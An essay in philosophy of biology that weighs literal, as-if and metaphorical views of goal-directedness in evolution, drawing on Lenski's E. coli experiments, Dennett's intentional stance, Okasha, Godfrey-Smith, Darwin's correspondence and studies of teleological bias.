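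Flint also asks how easily one can give a system a new target. A few changes to the robot's memory would make it carry the ball uphill, whereas no tiny change will make the ball roll to a different place by itself. An evolving population lies somewhere in between. No memory register holds its target, but changing what it lives on can often redirect it.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single ancestral strain and fed them all the same small amount of glucose. Every day researchers move one per cent of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold before the glucose runs out. That growth takes between six and seven generations, and the experiment has now run for more than 75,000 generations. The researchers regularly freeze samples, which they can revive later to compete against their descendants.

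The flasks meet McShea's conditions. The surroundings are physical, they enclose the whole population, and the experimenters have kept them nearly constant for decades. Fitness rose in all twelve populations, quickly at first and then more slowly. On average, the bacteria grew about 37 per cent faster than the ancestor after 2,000 generations and about 70 per cent faster after 50,000. The cells also became larger in all twelve populations.

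This regularity is impressive, but by itself it doesn't show plasticity or persistence very clearly, because the populations all started from the same place and nothing disturbed them apart from the usual mutations. Two further experiments by Lenski's group provide the missing evidence. In one, published in 1995, the researchers took bacteria from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations and moved them to a different sugar, maltose. Some grew well on it at first and others badly. After 1,000 generations on maltose, the differences in fitness had largely disappeared. The populations had reached similar fitness from different starting points, which is what plasticity means. Differences in cell size remained, so larger cells, although they evolved in every flask, look more like a by-product than something the populations would reach from any starting point.

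In the other experiment, published in 2000, the researchers gave bacteria one or two harmful mutations and let them evolve for 200 generations. Most of the types with harmful mutations gained more fitness than bacteria without them did over the same period. This is fairly good evidence of persistence with respect to fitness.

The growth medium in the flasks also contains a good deal of citrate, a second possible food that *E. coli* normally can't take up when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population evolved the ability to eat it and became several times larger. The other eleven have never done so in the same surroundings. In 2008, Zachary Blount, Lenski and a colleague used frozen samples to restart the successful population from many points in its past. Citrate use evolved again several times, but only in samples from generation 20,000 or later, so some earlier change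 must have made it more likely.

Evolution in Lenski's flasks was not very plastic with respect to citrate, because whether a population evolved to use it depended on where the population started. But the surroundings also mattered. In 2016 a different group starved *E. coli* for long periods with citrate available and got dozens of citrate users, some within as few as 12 generations. In McShea's terms, these conditions were a stronger field. The glucose and daily transfers in Lenski's flasks made faster growth on glucose very likely, while the use of citrate depended mostly on each population's history.

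### Naming the goal in advance

McShea can say that the eleven populations failed to reach a goal, or that eating citrate was never their goal. Both answers fit the theory, which allows goals to be missed and to be unspecific. But one would like a way to choose between them that doesn't depend on knowing the outcome. *E. coli* in the flasks would have benefited from citrate all along, so usefulness isn't enough to make something a goal.

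*Defining optimization*, an essay on definitions like Flint's, raises this as a general difficulty. Whatever a system ends up doing, someone can say afterwards that it was optimising for that. The essay does not treat the problem as serious, but says a good definition should deal with it. Flint's definition partly does, because it requires the system to reach the same target from many starting points, which can be tested by experiment. Fitness on maltose passed this test, but cell size did not.

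The goal that passes is also the least informative. Anyone could have predicted in 1988 that bacteria growing on glucose would get better at growing on glucose, since this follows almost directly from the definition of natural selection. The prediction isn't quite empty, because even mean fitness doesn't have to rise in every kind of population, but it leaves out what the bacteria will be like. A prediction about a particular trait would be more informative. The rails are a better case in this respect, because once one lineage has lost its flight on an island without predators, we can reasonably predict that the next will too, and that prediction could be wrong.

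It is also unclear whether the bacteria have a fixed target. Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski found in 2013 that a curve with no upper limit described the rise in fitness better than one that levelled off. Flint discusses the similar case of a person working to make money, who has a direction but no final state because there is no highest bank balance. Flint still counts this as optimisation, which seems sensible but stretches the idea of a small set of targets.

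The literal view has more difficulty with a target that moves because the population moves. In one of Lenski's flasks, two types of bacteria have lived together for thousands of generations. One grows faster on glucose, the other lives partly on what the first releases, and each does better when it is rare. What selection favours in that flask therefore depends on which bacteria are in it. Rosenblueth and colleagues allowed moving goals, but in their example of a cat chasing a mouse, the goal is separate from its pursuer. McShea's partial answer is that a field can come from the things it steers, as when cells in an embryo secrete the chemicals whose gradients direct them. The field must still change slowly compared with those things. Where each species is the main part of the other's surroundings, as with parasites and their hosts, both may change at about the same speed, and then McShea's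 condition is not met.

### Whether goal-directed things have anything in common

Okasha raises a more basic doubt about whether goal-directed processes form a natural kind, a class that exists in nature whether or not people find it convenient. Nagel and Mayr both assumed that they do. Okasha points out that biologists outside neuroscience and psychology seldom use the term. The class is also so mixed that learning how a tadpole turns into a frog teaches us nothing about how a salmon finds its way home.

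Okasha also thinks that behaviour alone can't reveal what the goal is. A salmon may still be heading for its home stream after the stream has dried up and no signal comes from it. Presumably something inside the salmon makes this true, so Okasha looks for an inner state that represents the goal. A population of bacteria has no such state, so on this account natural selection does not count as goal-directed.

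McShea would reply that Okasha is looking in the wrong place, since the cases share the arrangement of entity and field. McShea offers this as an empirical claim, not a definition. Other arrangements are possible in principle but would be too fragile to work. A car could drive across a city by following a fixed list of turns, without outside information, but its first small error would make it crash.

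This is a good argument that goal-directed things need guidance from their surroundings. It is less convincing as evidence that they form a natural kind, because the fields are at least as varied as the things inside them. They include a chemical gradient, the Milky Way, a neon sign outside a restaurant and the absence of predators on an island. All are large and long-lasting compared with what they steer, but it would be difficult to learn about one by studying another. A lineage also responds to its field in an unusual way. A bacterium that drifts off course turns round, whereas a lineage changes course because some members die or leave few offspring. McShea accepts that talk of ecological fields only restates natural selection, and says its purpose is to show the resemblance to other systems.

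McShea also accepts that a marble in a bowl is goal-directed to a small degree, and an embryo to a much greater one. We can measure the degree, for example, by how reliably a thing returns after a disturbance or how far from the goal it can start. Such measures could show that a lineage is more or less persistent than a marble, but they put both on the same scale. Anyone who says, in McShea's sense, that Lenski's bacteria had the goal of growing faster on glucose must also say that the marble has the goal of reaching the bottom of the bowl.

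## The as-if view: treating evolution and organisms as designers and agents

The philosopher Daniel Dennett tests whether something has beliefs or goals by asking whether we can predict its behavior better by supposing that it does. Supposing that a marble in a bowl has a goal doesn't improve our predictions, because gravity and the shape of the bowl are already enough to predict how it will move.

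### A chess computer seen in three ways

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett describes three strategies, or "stances", for predicting what a thing will do. A chess computer illustrates all three. From the physical stance, one predicts its next move from the state of its circuits and the laws of physics. This should always work in principle, but nobody could do it during a game. From the design stance, one ignores the circuits, assumes that the machine works as its makers intended, and predicts the move from a description of the program. This is much easier, but it fails if a chip overheats. From the intentional stance, one treats the machine as a rational agent. If one assumes that it wants to win and knows it would lose a rook by taking its opponent's knight, one can predict that it will leave the knight alone. An opponent who has never seen the program can make this prediction in seconds.

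To use the intentional stance, one works out which beliefs and desires a thing ought to have in its situation and predicts that it will act rationally on them. Dennett finds that this works for people, clams and thermostats. It even works for apple trees. For example, a gardener in a place with late storms should plant varieties that are "cautious about concluding that it is spring". An electrician once told him that lightning wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one.

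Dennett held that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail really is a believer. In a passage in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he compares a human observer with a Martian who predicts everything by physics. The human overhears a woman on the phone learning that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner and asking him to buy wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian gets the same result by calculating the paths of countless particles, and finds the human's success miraculous. If the husband had met a traffic jam and taken another road, the particles would have moved quite differently, but the bottle would still have arrived. The Martian's calculations are correct, but they don't reveal this pattern.

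### Reasons that nobody had

Some ground-nesting birds pretend to have a broken wing when a predator comes near their chicks. *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances* (Von Bülow, 2014) quotes the reasoning that Dennett wrote out for such a bird in 1983. The predator will soon find the chicks unless something distracts it. It would chase the parent if it thought it could catch her, and it would think so if she seemed unable to fly. The display evolved because it deceives predators, so this reasoning explains why the display exists even if nobody ever had those thoughts. Dennett didn't suppose that the bird has them. He called such a reason a free-floating rationale and said that it was recognised by Mother Nature, "That is to say: nobody."

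The bird may understand some of the rationale. Okasha describes Carolyn Ristau's work on piping plovers, which adjust the display to the predator's position and movements. Ristau concluded that the plover wants to lead the intruder away. The rationale would be the same even if Ristau were wrong, so Dennett can use it without knowing what a plover thinks.

Biologists find such rationales by reverse engineering, which means assuming that a thing's parts are there for reasons and trying to work them out. Von Bülow illustrates how this can produce knowledge with the example of a hammer. Someone who digs up only the head can infer the shape of the handle's end from the hole, because the two must once have fitted together. A palaeontologist infers much of an animal's body from a single bone in the same way. Neither could learn much about the missing parts from the physics of the metal or the bone.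 Dennett applied the method very widely and defended it against Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin's argument that some traits are by-products, like the spandrels between arches.

### No sharp line

In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), Dennett answers two philosophers, Ringen and Bennett. Ringen wanted him to choose between explaining purpose away through natural selection and accepting it as real and irreducible, but Dennett refused. He thought that no system has real purpose in the full sense, which would require it to respond appropriately, and on principle, to any new circumstance. In his view, people only come closer to this than other things do, as some bearings come closer than others to having no friction.

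Natural selection is a rather poor approximation of an engineer, because it can only filter variants, tending to spread suitable ones once they arise but not producing them. Dennett pointed out that some engineers are like this too, adopting a good solution only if it happens to occur to them. He therefore saw only a difference of degree between selection and an engineer.

The as-if view differs from the literal view. For McShea, a torpedo has a goal because of its physical relation to the sound of a ship, whether or not anyone finds it useful to say so. Dennett thought the pattern is objective but that one can see it only by adopting the stance. The as-if view also differs from the metaphorical view. A 2016 article, *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, groups Dennett's design stance with views on which talk of purpose is shorthand for causal descriptions that are too cumbersome to use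 every time. That grouping is only partly right, since one can write out a shorthand in full without losing anything, whereas the Martian's full description leaves out the pattern. Dennett was happy to mix the literal and the metaphorical, and called the mixture "a feature, not a bug" in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2011), an exchange with the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith.

But selection does worse than the chess computer on Dennett's own test. Ringen thought one could predict that snails with a parasite that castrates them would evolve their best response. Dennett replied that this response might not evolve, in which case the snails may die out and take the parasites with them, or the two may settle into a fairly stable cycle. He concluded that we have only "the rationales of hindsight". Hindsight can still lead to discoveries, as with the hammer, but it is much weaker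 than knowing that the computer will leave the knight alone.

### Whether Mother Nature believes anything

Von Bülow accepts the three stances but thinks the intentional stance is too elaborate for natural selection. Suppose we treat selection in one population as a breeder, Mother Nature, who wants animals that reproduce well. We could then say she believes that good eyesight helps these animals survive, and that animals in a dark cave should use their resources for something other than eyes.

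Beliefs help to explain what people do because beliefs can be false. If a driver wants to stop but mistakes the clutch for the brake, the wish to stop doesn't alone explain what happens. Von Bülow therefore asks whether Mother Nature can make mistakes. Lightning might kill several keen-eyed animals, so that those with worse sight leave more young for a while, but such luck evens out over many generations and large numbers. The facts about eyesight are therefore enough to explain what selection favours, and we never have to say that it favoured a trait because of a false belief about the trait's benefits.

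Von Bülow perhaps gives too little weight to chance, since a single new mutant with a 10 per cent advantage usually disappears. But this doesn't make the beliefs any more useful, because the mutant was lost through bad luck, whereas the confused driver will press the clutch again next time. A defender of Dennett could point instead to the insects that lay eggs on car bonnets, as if their lineage still believed that every shiny surface was water. But the outdated "belief" is in the insects, and selection acts against it as soon as eggs die on bonnets, provided that the insects differ in where they lay.

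Von Bülow finds the design stance unsuitable too, because natural selection isn't itself designed and one can't infer one part of it from another. The only sign of design is that it produces well-adapted organisms, and this doesn't show that it has a function, because everything would have functions if regularly having an effect were enough.

The simpler alternative is what von Bülow calls the selection stance. We take a set of varying things, pick out a quality, and assume that some process keeps filtering the set so that things with more of that quality become more common. For organisms, the quality is the ability to reproduce, along with whatever promotes it. The stance also fits learning by reward and punishment, and the immune system, in which the antibodies that react best to an infection become more common. It doesn't require an agent. We still need the richer stances to see why a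 trait helps. The broken-wing display, for example, makes sense only if we consider what the predator wants and believes, but we don't have to attribute beliefs to selection itself. Von Bülow had not worked out the selection stance formally, so it is more an outline than a theory.

### Unity of purpose

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha separated two kinds of agential thinking that Dennett had treated together. According to Wilson, type 1 treats something that evolved, usually an organism, as an agent, while type 2 treats natural selection itself as one. Wilson says Okasha largely accepts type 1.

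Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, and a biologist may explain this by saying that they want the hive to raise the queen's offspring instead. Okasha thinks a bee's nervous system is too simple for such a wish, and takes the sentence as a statement about the behaviour's evolutionary function. He thinks biologists talk about wants instead of just stating the function because a want belongs to the whole animal, while a function belongs to a single trait. Saying what a bee wants therefore assumes that its traits evolved because they all contribute to one end, its fitness or inclusive fitness. This assumption, which Okasha calls unity of purpose, is empirical and sometimes false.

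In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome with genes that kill the sperm carrying a Y, so they father only daughters. Suppose an ordinary male has 20 offspring and passes its X to 10 of them. If a male with the sperm-killing X has only 15 offspring, all 15 inherit that X. This male has 25% fewer offspring than the ordinary male, but 50% more offspring inherit its X. The chromosome can therefore spread even though the male isn't trying to achieve anything by destroying its own sperm.

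A parasite can also break down an organism's unity. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws on the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. The ant's foraging helps the ant reproduce, but its climbing helps the fluke reproduce, so a biologist who treats the ant as a single agent will misunderstand the climbing.

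Such conflicts occur in many species, but organisms have evolved ways of suppressing most of them. For example, the cell division that produces sperm and eggs usually gives each chromosome in a pair an equal chance of reaching the offspring. Where such mechanisms work, genes spread most when they help the whole organism reproduce. Okasha concludes that treating the organism as an agent then captures a real pattern that a list of its traits and their functions would leave out.

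Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees. If a single trait that evolved for some other reason were enough to destroy unity, probably no organism would have it. People also have plenty of conflicting motives and still count as agents. In Wilson's example, red fire ant workers kill certain queens that lack a gene variant that the workers carry. We could treat the variant as an agent eliminating a rival, or the workers as agents that recognise and attack a kind of queen. We can't choose between these descriptions by looking for unity of purpose. It seems better to treat a lack of unity as a warning that agential thinking is likely to fail than to treat unity as a strict condition.

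According to Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, Okasha thinks less of type 2 because the image of a chooser leads people to expect ever-rising fitness and perfectly adapted organisms, and selection guarantees neither. Selection's lack of a mind isn't the problem, since honeybees don't literally want things either. Selection also appears to lack unity of purpose, since it favours the sperm-killing X but would also favour genes elsewhere in the fly that stopped the killing. Von Bülow mentions a similar problem on a larger scale, where selection makes predators better at catching prey and prey better at escaping.

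### Prediction or description

Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, criticizes Okasha for asking how well the idea of agency describes organisms rather than whether it helps biologists make predictions. Ecologists accept models that include fractions of a rabbit, although no such rabbits exist. In Gardner's view, biologists need an agent with a goal to say what a trait's optimum is, because the optimum is whatever best achieves that goal. They don't have to believe that the trait has reached its optimum.

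The sex ratios of parasitic wasps show what this sort of reasoning can do. In some species, several mothers lay eggs in the same host, and the young mate with one another before the daughters leave. Imagine that each mother wants as many grandchildren as possible. If a mother is alone, her sons can only compete with each other for her own daughters, so she should have just enough sons to mate with them all. If there are other mothers, her sons can mate with their daughters too, and extra sons become more worthwhile. Suppose there are n mothers who lay the same number of eggs, the others produce a share s of sons, and one mother produces a share x. Her number of grandchildren is then proportional to

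(1 − x) + [x / (x + (n − 1)s)] × [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − s)]

The first term is the number of those she gets through her daughters. The second is her sons' share of the matings multiplied by the number of daughters in the host. When all the mothers produce sons in the proportion s = (n − 1)/2n, none can gain by changing her own proportion. This value is 25 per cent for two mothers, 40 per cent for five, and nearly 50 per cent for a large number. William Hamilton published this result in 1967, and biologists have since found that in several species the share of sons rises with the number of mothers, roughly as predicted.

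A model of gene frequencies leads to the same formula, so the wasp example doesn't prove that biologists need to imagine an agent. It does show that imagining one can be a quick way to reach a correct and surprising prediction. But the same method would fail for the fruit fly, because a male that wanted as many grandchildren as possible would have no reason to kill half its sperm. To know when to trust the method, biologists have to know whether an animal's genes have the same interests, which is what Okasha was asking, so they need an accurate description even if they only want to make predictions.

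Gardner's approach does make some disputes disappear. When a white blood cell engulfs a bacterium, we can treat the cell as an agent maximising its inclusive fitness, or treat the action as part of the whole body's response to infection. All the body's cells are genetically identical, so the same outcome is optimal for the cell and the body. Gardner considers both descriptions equally valid because they give the same predictions. Okasha is more inclined to ask whether the adaptation belongs to the cell or the body.

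According to Veit, Okasha answered in *Reply to Dennett, Gardner and Rubin* (2019) that neither the popularity of the agential model nor the fact that all models are strictly false shows that this model is useful. He suggested that agential thinking may be almost addictive, so biologists could go on using it where it brings no clear benefit. This is a reasonable reply to the point about rabbits, but not to a case like the wasps, where the benefit is easy to see.

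### Any behaviour maximises something

A stone that rolls into a ditch behaves just as it would if it wanted to be there. As with Flint's optimisers, we can always find a goal that fits the behaviour afterwards, which makes as-if talk seem empty.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo prove a version of this in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), with technical details in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). They consider a system that receives inputs and produces outputs step by step. An observer can attribute to the system any imagined environment that includes a signal for success. The attribution is permissible if no other behaviour would give the system a higher chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. The imagined environment needn't resemble the real one, because it stands for what the system supposedly believes.

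On this definition, every system has some permissible goal and set of beliefs. For instance, if success is certain whatever the system does, any behaviour is optimal. A stricter test, which requires the observed behaviour to be the only optimal one, still admits every deterministic system, because we can imagine an environment in which the slightest departure from that behaviour ruins the system's chances for ever. The stone can then be assigned the belief that it must roll exactly as it does. Systems that behave randomly fail the stricter test, because a random mixture of behaviours can be optimal only if each behaviour in it is optimal too. McGregor and colleagues call this, in a sense, a no-go theorem, and say that their framework still lacks a way to tell which attributions are better than others.

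A stricter test examines the system's internal states. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, check whether these states can stand for beliefs about hidden facts, and whether the system acts optimally on those beliefs. Compression is the most promising idea for a test based on behaviour alone. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description. A "device" description lists the output that follows each input, and an "agent" description names the function that the system optimises. The paper uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description given the behaviour, and tests the method on an object moving around a simple grid.

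If the grid has 100 squares and the object can move in four directions, a full list of its moves needs two bits per square, or 200 bits. If the object always heads for one particular square, we need only about seven bits to name that square, plus a general rule for finding short routes. Naming the goal then shortens the description, and it also lets us predict what the object will do from squares where nobody has yet seen it. The goal of "moving exactly as it does" doesn't shorten the description, because stating it requires the whole list. Saying that the stone wants to be in the ditch doesn't help either, since gravity and the slope already give a short description. Von Bülow makes the same point about an oxygen atom that "wants" to complete its electron shell. A goal is more useful for describing the wasps, because one goal gives the right trend for any number of mothers.

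*Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that compression depends only on what a system actually does. It proposes instead that agents are systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. An insect that lays its eggs on a car bonnet probably fails this test, since it would presumably lay them there however many died. A population of such insects might pass, given enough generations, because selection would favour any that avoided bonnets. Lenski's bacteria did something similar when the researchers changed their sugar. This gives type 2 thinking some support, but only if suitable variants arise first, which is the condition Dennett attached to selection.

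## The metaphor view: goal talk as personification

Someone can accept that goal talk sometimes yields good predictions, as it did for the sex ratios of wasps, and still regard it as a figure of speech. Darwin regarded the term "natural selection" this way. Some readers thought that "selection" implied a conscious choice, and in 1861 he answered them in a passage added to the *Origin* (reproduced on Darwin Online). He conceded that the term was literally a misnomer. But he pointed out that chemists spoke of "elective affinities" although no acid elects the base it combines with, and that nobody objected when an author wrote of gravity "ruling the movements of the planets". He thought such metaphors "almost necessary for brevity". By "Nature" he meant only the combined action of many natural laws.

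### Darwin's misnomer

According to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Natural Selection*, the botanist Asa Gray objected in 1857 that Darwin was using "natural selection" as if it named an agent. Darwin replied that he used the term much as a geologist uses "denudation", and wrote out what he would otherwise have to say each time. This definition is 57 words long, which shows that he did need a shorter term. The definition describes the struggle for life, the preservation of slight useful variations and their inheritance, without mentioning anyone who chooses. So from the start Darwin could give the causal restatement that the metaphorical reading requires.

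The comparison with gravity explains what Darwin meant, and he expected the objections to fade "with a little familiarity". But five years later Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently, wrote to him that intelligent people were still misunderstanding it. One recent article had accused Darwin of not seeing that selection needs an intelligent chooser to watch over it, and the French philosopher Paul Janet had made a similar complaint. Wallace blamed the term and Darwin's habit of writing about nature as if it were a person. He proposed replacing it with Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest", which he considered a plain statement of the facts. He also thought "natural selection" was not a very accurate metaphor, because nature mostly exterminates the worst variants rather than picking out the best.

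Darwin agreed that Spencer's phrase had advantages. But in his reply, which the Darwin Correspondence Project dates to three days later, he complained that it could not be used as a noun governing a verb. It is natural to write that natural selection favours long tails, but awkward to write that survival of the fittest favours them. This was inconvenient for Darwin, but it made the phrase harder to personify, as Wallace wanted.

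From 1869 Darwin used both "natural selection" and "survival of the fittest" in the *Origin*. The newer term removed one misunderstanding but soon introduced another. The Darwin Correspondence Project's *Survival of the fittest* describes how James Martineau took it in 1871 to mean the survival of the better, and many people have since taken it to mean the survival of the strongest. It is also unclear how much "natural selection" was to blame for the first misunderstanding. Janet had defended final causes in an earlier review of the *Origin*, and Darwin doubted that any term would have made the subject clear to some readers.

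### Populations without agents

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith offers a modern description of evolution without agents in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). A Darwinian population is a collection of particular things that can evolve by natural selection. The things may be organisms, cells or chromosomes, but they are always material objects. Godfrey-Smith doesn't look for a strict boundary around such populations. Some are simply more Darwinian than others, and he compares them along several dimensions:

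- Fidelity of heredity is Lewontin's condition of heredity, treated as a matter of degree. If fidelity is too low, copying errors destroy adaptations faster than selection can build them.
- Abundance of variation does the same for Lewontin's condition of variation.
- Competition is the extent to which one member's reproduction comes at the expense of another's.
- Smoothness of the fitness landscape means that small changes in an organism make only small differences to its fitness. Where small changes have large and erratic effects, a population can't improve gradually.
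- Dependence on intrinsic character is the extent to which members succeed because of what they are like and not because of where they happen to be. Massimo Pigliucci, reviewing the book, gives the example of a tune that spreads because its publisher has good access to advertising.

The cells of a human body reproduce, differ slightly through mutation, and pass on the differences, so they are a Darwinian population, but a weak one. They compete very little unless they become cancerous. Whether a cell can have descendants in the next human generation depends mostly on whether it belongs to the line that produces eggs or sperm, and a liver cell can't join that line by functioning better. Their distant ancestors lived as single cells and competed with one another. Godfrey-Smith calls the change since then "de-Darwinizing", and one can describe it without attributing goals to any cell.

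On this view, nothing persists through the change. When a gene copies itself, the result is two molecules with similar sequences, much as a parent and child are two animals with similar features. Dawkins's selfish gene, by contrast, is a single agent that survives for thousands of generations in the form of its copies. Veit quotes Godfrey-Smith on why agential thinking leads people to this idea. Anything that pursues a goal over thousands of generations has to last that long, so people who think of evolution as the pursuit of goals will look for something that does.

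But evolution by natural selection doesn't require anything that lasts. Suppose no two people have the same height, and that tall people have more children. If the parents of the next generation are on average 2 cm taller than the population, and children inherit half of such a difference, the next generation will be 1 cm taller on average. The calculation uses only a resemblance between parents and children. Dennett suspected that anyone who worked out what caused such a resemblance would find faithfully copied units after all. In humans they would find genes, but the calculation would be the same if the resemblance had some other cause. I think this is Godfrey-Smith's best argument, because he identifies a specific false belief that the metaphor encourages.

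### The request for bad examples

Godfrey-Smith also borrowed the phrase "Darwinian paranoia" from Richard Francis's book *Why Men Won't Ask for Directions* (2004) to describe the habit of explaining every evolutionary outcome by "reasons, plots, and strategies". Like Okasha, Godfrey-Smith thinks the habit is almost addictive. He thinks this is because an agenda makes sense of the facts in a way that a list of causes doesn't. People used to such explanations may replace one agenda with another, but they become reluctant to do without one.

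In the 2011 exchange between Dennett and colleagues, Dennett praised the book highly but called the phrase propaganda. He had expected "a parade of Bad Examples" of biologists who had wasted their time or missed a simpler truth because they thought about agents, but he found none. He pointed out that biologists use strategic language in every part of their subject, and that someone studying the arms race between transposons and the genetic elements that combat them would be astonished to hear that she suffered from paranoia. Dennett added that Godfrey-Smith used such language too, writing of cells whose activities the larger organism "suppressed", of ways of "dealing with this problem", and of "the alignment of reproductive interests".

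Godfrey-Smith answered that some of this was ordinary causal language. Saying that one member of a group prevents the others from reproducing doesn't attribute a goal to it, any more than saying that a dam prevents a flood does. He admitted that "problem" and "interests" were agential terms.

Godfrey-Smith also clarified that he objected to the idea that evolution is a contest between underlying agents, so that one must always ask who benefits. He accepted selection, adaptation and optimality. Dennett regards the question of who benefits as central to all evolutionary thinking, so the two really did disagree. But Godfrey-Smith conceded that if biologists defend agential thinking only because it has worked so far, one can't refute them on principle. One would have to compare its good and bad results with those of other methods, which he had not done in his book.

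### Helpers that never help their own kind

Godfrey-Smith did offer one example, taken from a 2009 paper by Jeff Fletcher and Michael Doebeli. In it, microbes reproduce without sex. Gene A makes its carrier release a chemical that helps its neighbours but lowers the carrier's own fitness. Gene B does the same by a different chemical route. A microbe with both genes dies because the two routes interfere with each other. The population therefore consists of A-helpers, B-helpers and free-riders that have neither gene. A-helpers always meet B-helpers, while free-riders meet only other free-riders.

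Suppose, for example, that a microbe leaves 10 offspring if it neither gives nor receives help, and that giving help reduces that number by 1 and receiving help raises it by 3. Every helper then leaves 12 offspring and every free-rider leaves 10. A and B both spread, although no carrier of either gene ever helps another carrier of the same gene. If the microbes met at random instead, free-riders would on average receive as much help as helpers did, without losing any offspring by helping, and both genes would decline.

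On a common agential account, altruism survives because it benefits something selfish at a lower level. When an animal helps its relatives, for instance, the gene for helping benefits its own copies. Someone who thought altruism always needed such a beneficiary would look for one among the microbes, find none, and wrongly predict that helping would die out.

The obvious reply is that A and B are exchanging favours, which biologists call reciprocal altruism. Dawkins has long treated this as part of selfish-gene thinking. Godfrey-Smith answers that reciprocity belongs to ordinary reasoning about selection. Calling A and B selfish beneficiaries only repeats that both do well, and calling them partners adds nothing true to the statement that they meet and help each other.

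I think this answer is right about the microbes, but it shows that agential thinking is unnecessary here, whereas the original charge was that it misleads us. A biologist who imagined A as looking for neighbours that would help it in return would make the correct prediction. The mistake comes from too narrow an idea of how a selfish gene can benefit. The case is also imaginary, so it isn't the kind of example Dennett asked for.

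The biologist David Queller, who also took part in the exchange, defended agential thinking with the example of sickle-cell disease. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene variant are protected from it, while people with two copies get sickle-cell disease. This is hard to see as serving an organism's goal, since two protected parents will have some children with the disease and some without protection. But we can treat each gene variant as an agent that does well when paired with the other variant and badly when paired with a copy of itself. Queller blames any wrong answers on ignorance of the genetics, which would also spoil a mathematical model. That is fair, but it means that treating the variants as agents helps only after the genetics has been worked out.

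### Bacteria called cheats

Veit tried to supply the missing examples. He argues that agential thinking can stop biologists from thinking of other hypotheses. His main case is an experiment with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. The ancestral cells float separately in a beaker of broth. Mutants soon arise that produce glue, which takes energy to make but holds them together in a mat at the surface, where there is plenty of oxygen. Later mutants make no glue but still get the oxygen. Biologists call these cells cheats, and they multiply until the mat falls apart.

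In 2010 Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested that the cheats might also be how the mat reproduces, because they can leave it and start new mats elsewhere. Katrin Hammerschmidt, Rainey and colleagues tested the idea by comparing mats that reproduced through cheats with mats whose cheats were removed by the experimenters. The mats that reproduced through cheats evolved higher fitness as groups. Veit thinks the hypothesis looks almost obvious in hindsight, and suspects that biologists were slow to consider it because "cheat" sounds like something to get rid of.

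Veit's other case is *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium whose cells gather into spore-producing bodies when they starve. One strain could make spores only by exploiting other strains. In an experiment, it first ruined the cooperation it depended on, then mutated into a type that made spores by itself and outcompeted the others. The biologist Corina Tarnita cited both species in 2017 when she proposed replacing "cooperators" and "cheats" with "producers" and "non-producers".

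These are better examples than Godfrey-Smith's because they involve real research, but they don't show that the word "cheat" delayed anyone. An idea can seem obvious in hindsight for many reasons, and we don't know how quickly microbiologists would have had this idea if they had always said "non-producer". Rainey and Kerr called their paper "Cheats as first propagules", so the word evidently didn't prevent them from having it. Veit accepts that agential language doesn't block hypotheses altogether and that biologists are unlikely ever to give it up. He argues that using it to describe social insects is fairly safe because biologists already understand them well, though he wonders what it adds beyond a neat summary.

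### Three seconds to answer

Veit's argument depends partly on psychology. If people see agents too readily, biologists may find agential explanations convincing whether or not they are good. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle with an opening. Of the first 34 viewers, all but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people. Stones that leave long tracks in Death Valley can give a similar impression. Varella (2018), in *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology*, notes that the tracks suggest the stones chose the shortest route, but that light winds and thin sheets of melting ice move them.

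Scientific training reduces this tendency without removing it. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, asked 80 physical scientists from leading American universities to judge whether one-sentence explanations were true or false. Some explanations gave natural things purposes that scientists reject, such as that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. Half of the scientists had about three seconds for each sentence, and the others had no time limit. The hurried scientists accepted 29 per cent of these unwarranted explanations, and the others accepted 15 per cent. The hurried group still did well on the control sentences, so they weren't answering carelessly. Students and members of the public accepted more of the unwarranted explanations than the scientists did. In a follow-up study, also described in The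 Psychologist, humanities scholars did about as well as the scientists, so the improvement seems to come from long education in general.

The study is good evidence that people slip into purpose explanations when they lack time to think. It is weaker evidence about evolutionary biology, because the scientists were not biologists, they had only about three seconds to respond, far less time than most research allows, and the experiment didn't vary the language people had heard beforehand. *Means to an end*, a 2025 study of moral judgement, tried to get people thinking about purposes before testing them. Those people accepted fewer mistaken purpose explanations, perhaps because the exercise prompted them to argue against it. Time pressure again increased the mistakes.

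*Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education* argues that students go wrong by assuming design, and that explaining a trait by its usefulness is not in itself an error. It describes a study in which Frank Keil asked seven- and eight-year-olds why plants and emeralds are green. Most preferred to say that plants are green because it helps there to be more of them, but that emeralds are green because they consist of tiny green parts. The answer about plants makes some sense, since chlorophyll does help plants live and reproduce. A student who says that greenness spread because it was useful may understand natural selection perfectly well, whereas one who says that plants became green because they needed to be has misunderstood it.

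This tendency seems to get in the way of learning. In 2017 Elizabeth Barnes and colleagues reported that undergraduates who were more inclined to explain things by their purpose learned less about natural selection during a course on evolutionary medicine. Whether the students accepted evolution made no clear difference to how much they learned. But the finding is a correlation, and it concerns how the students already thought, not how their teachers spoke.

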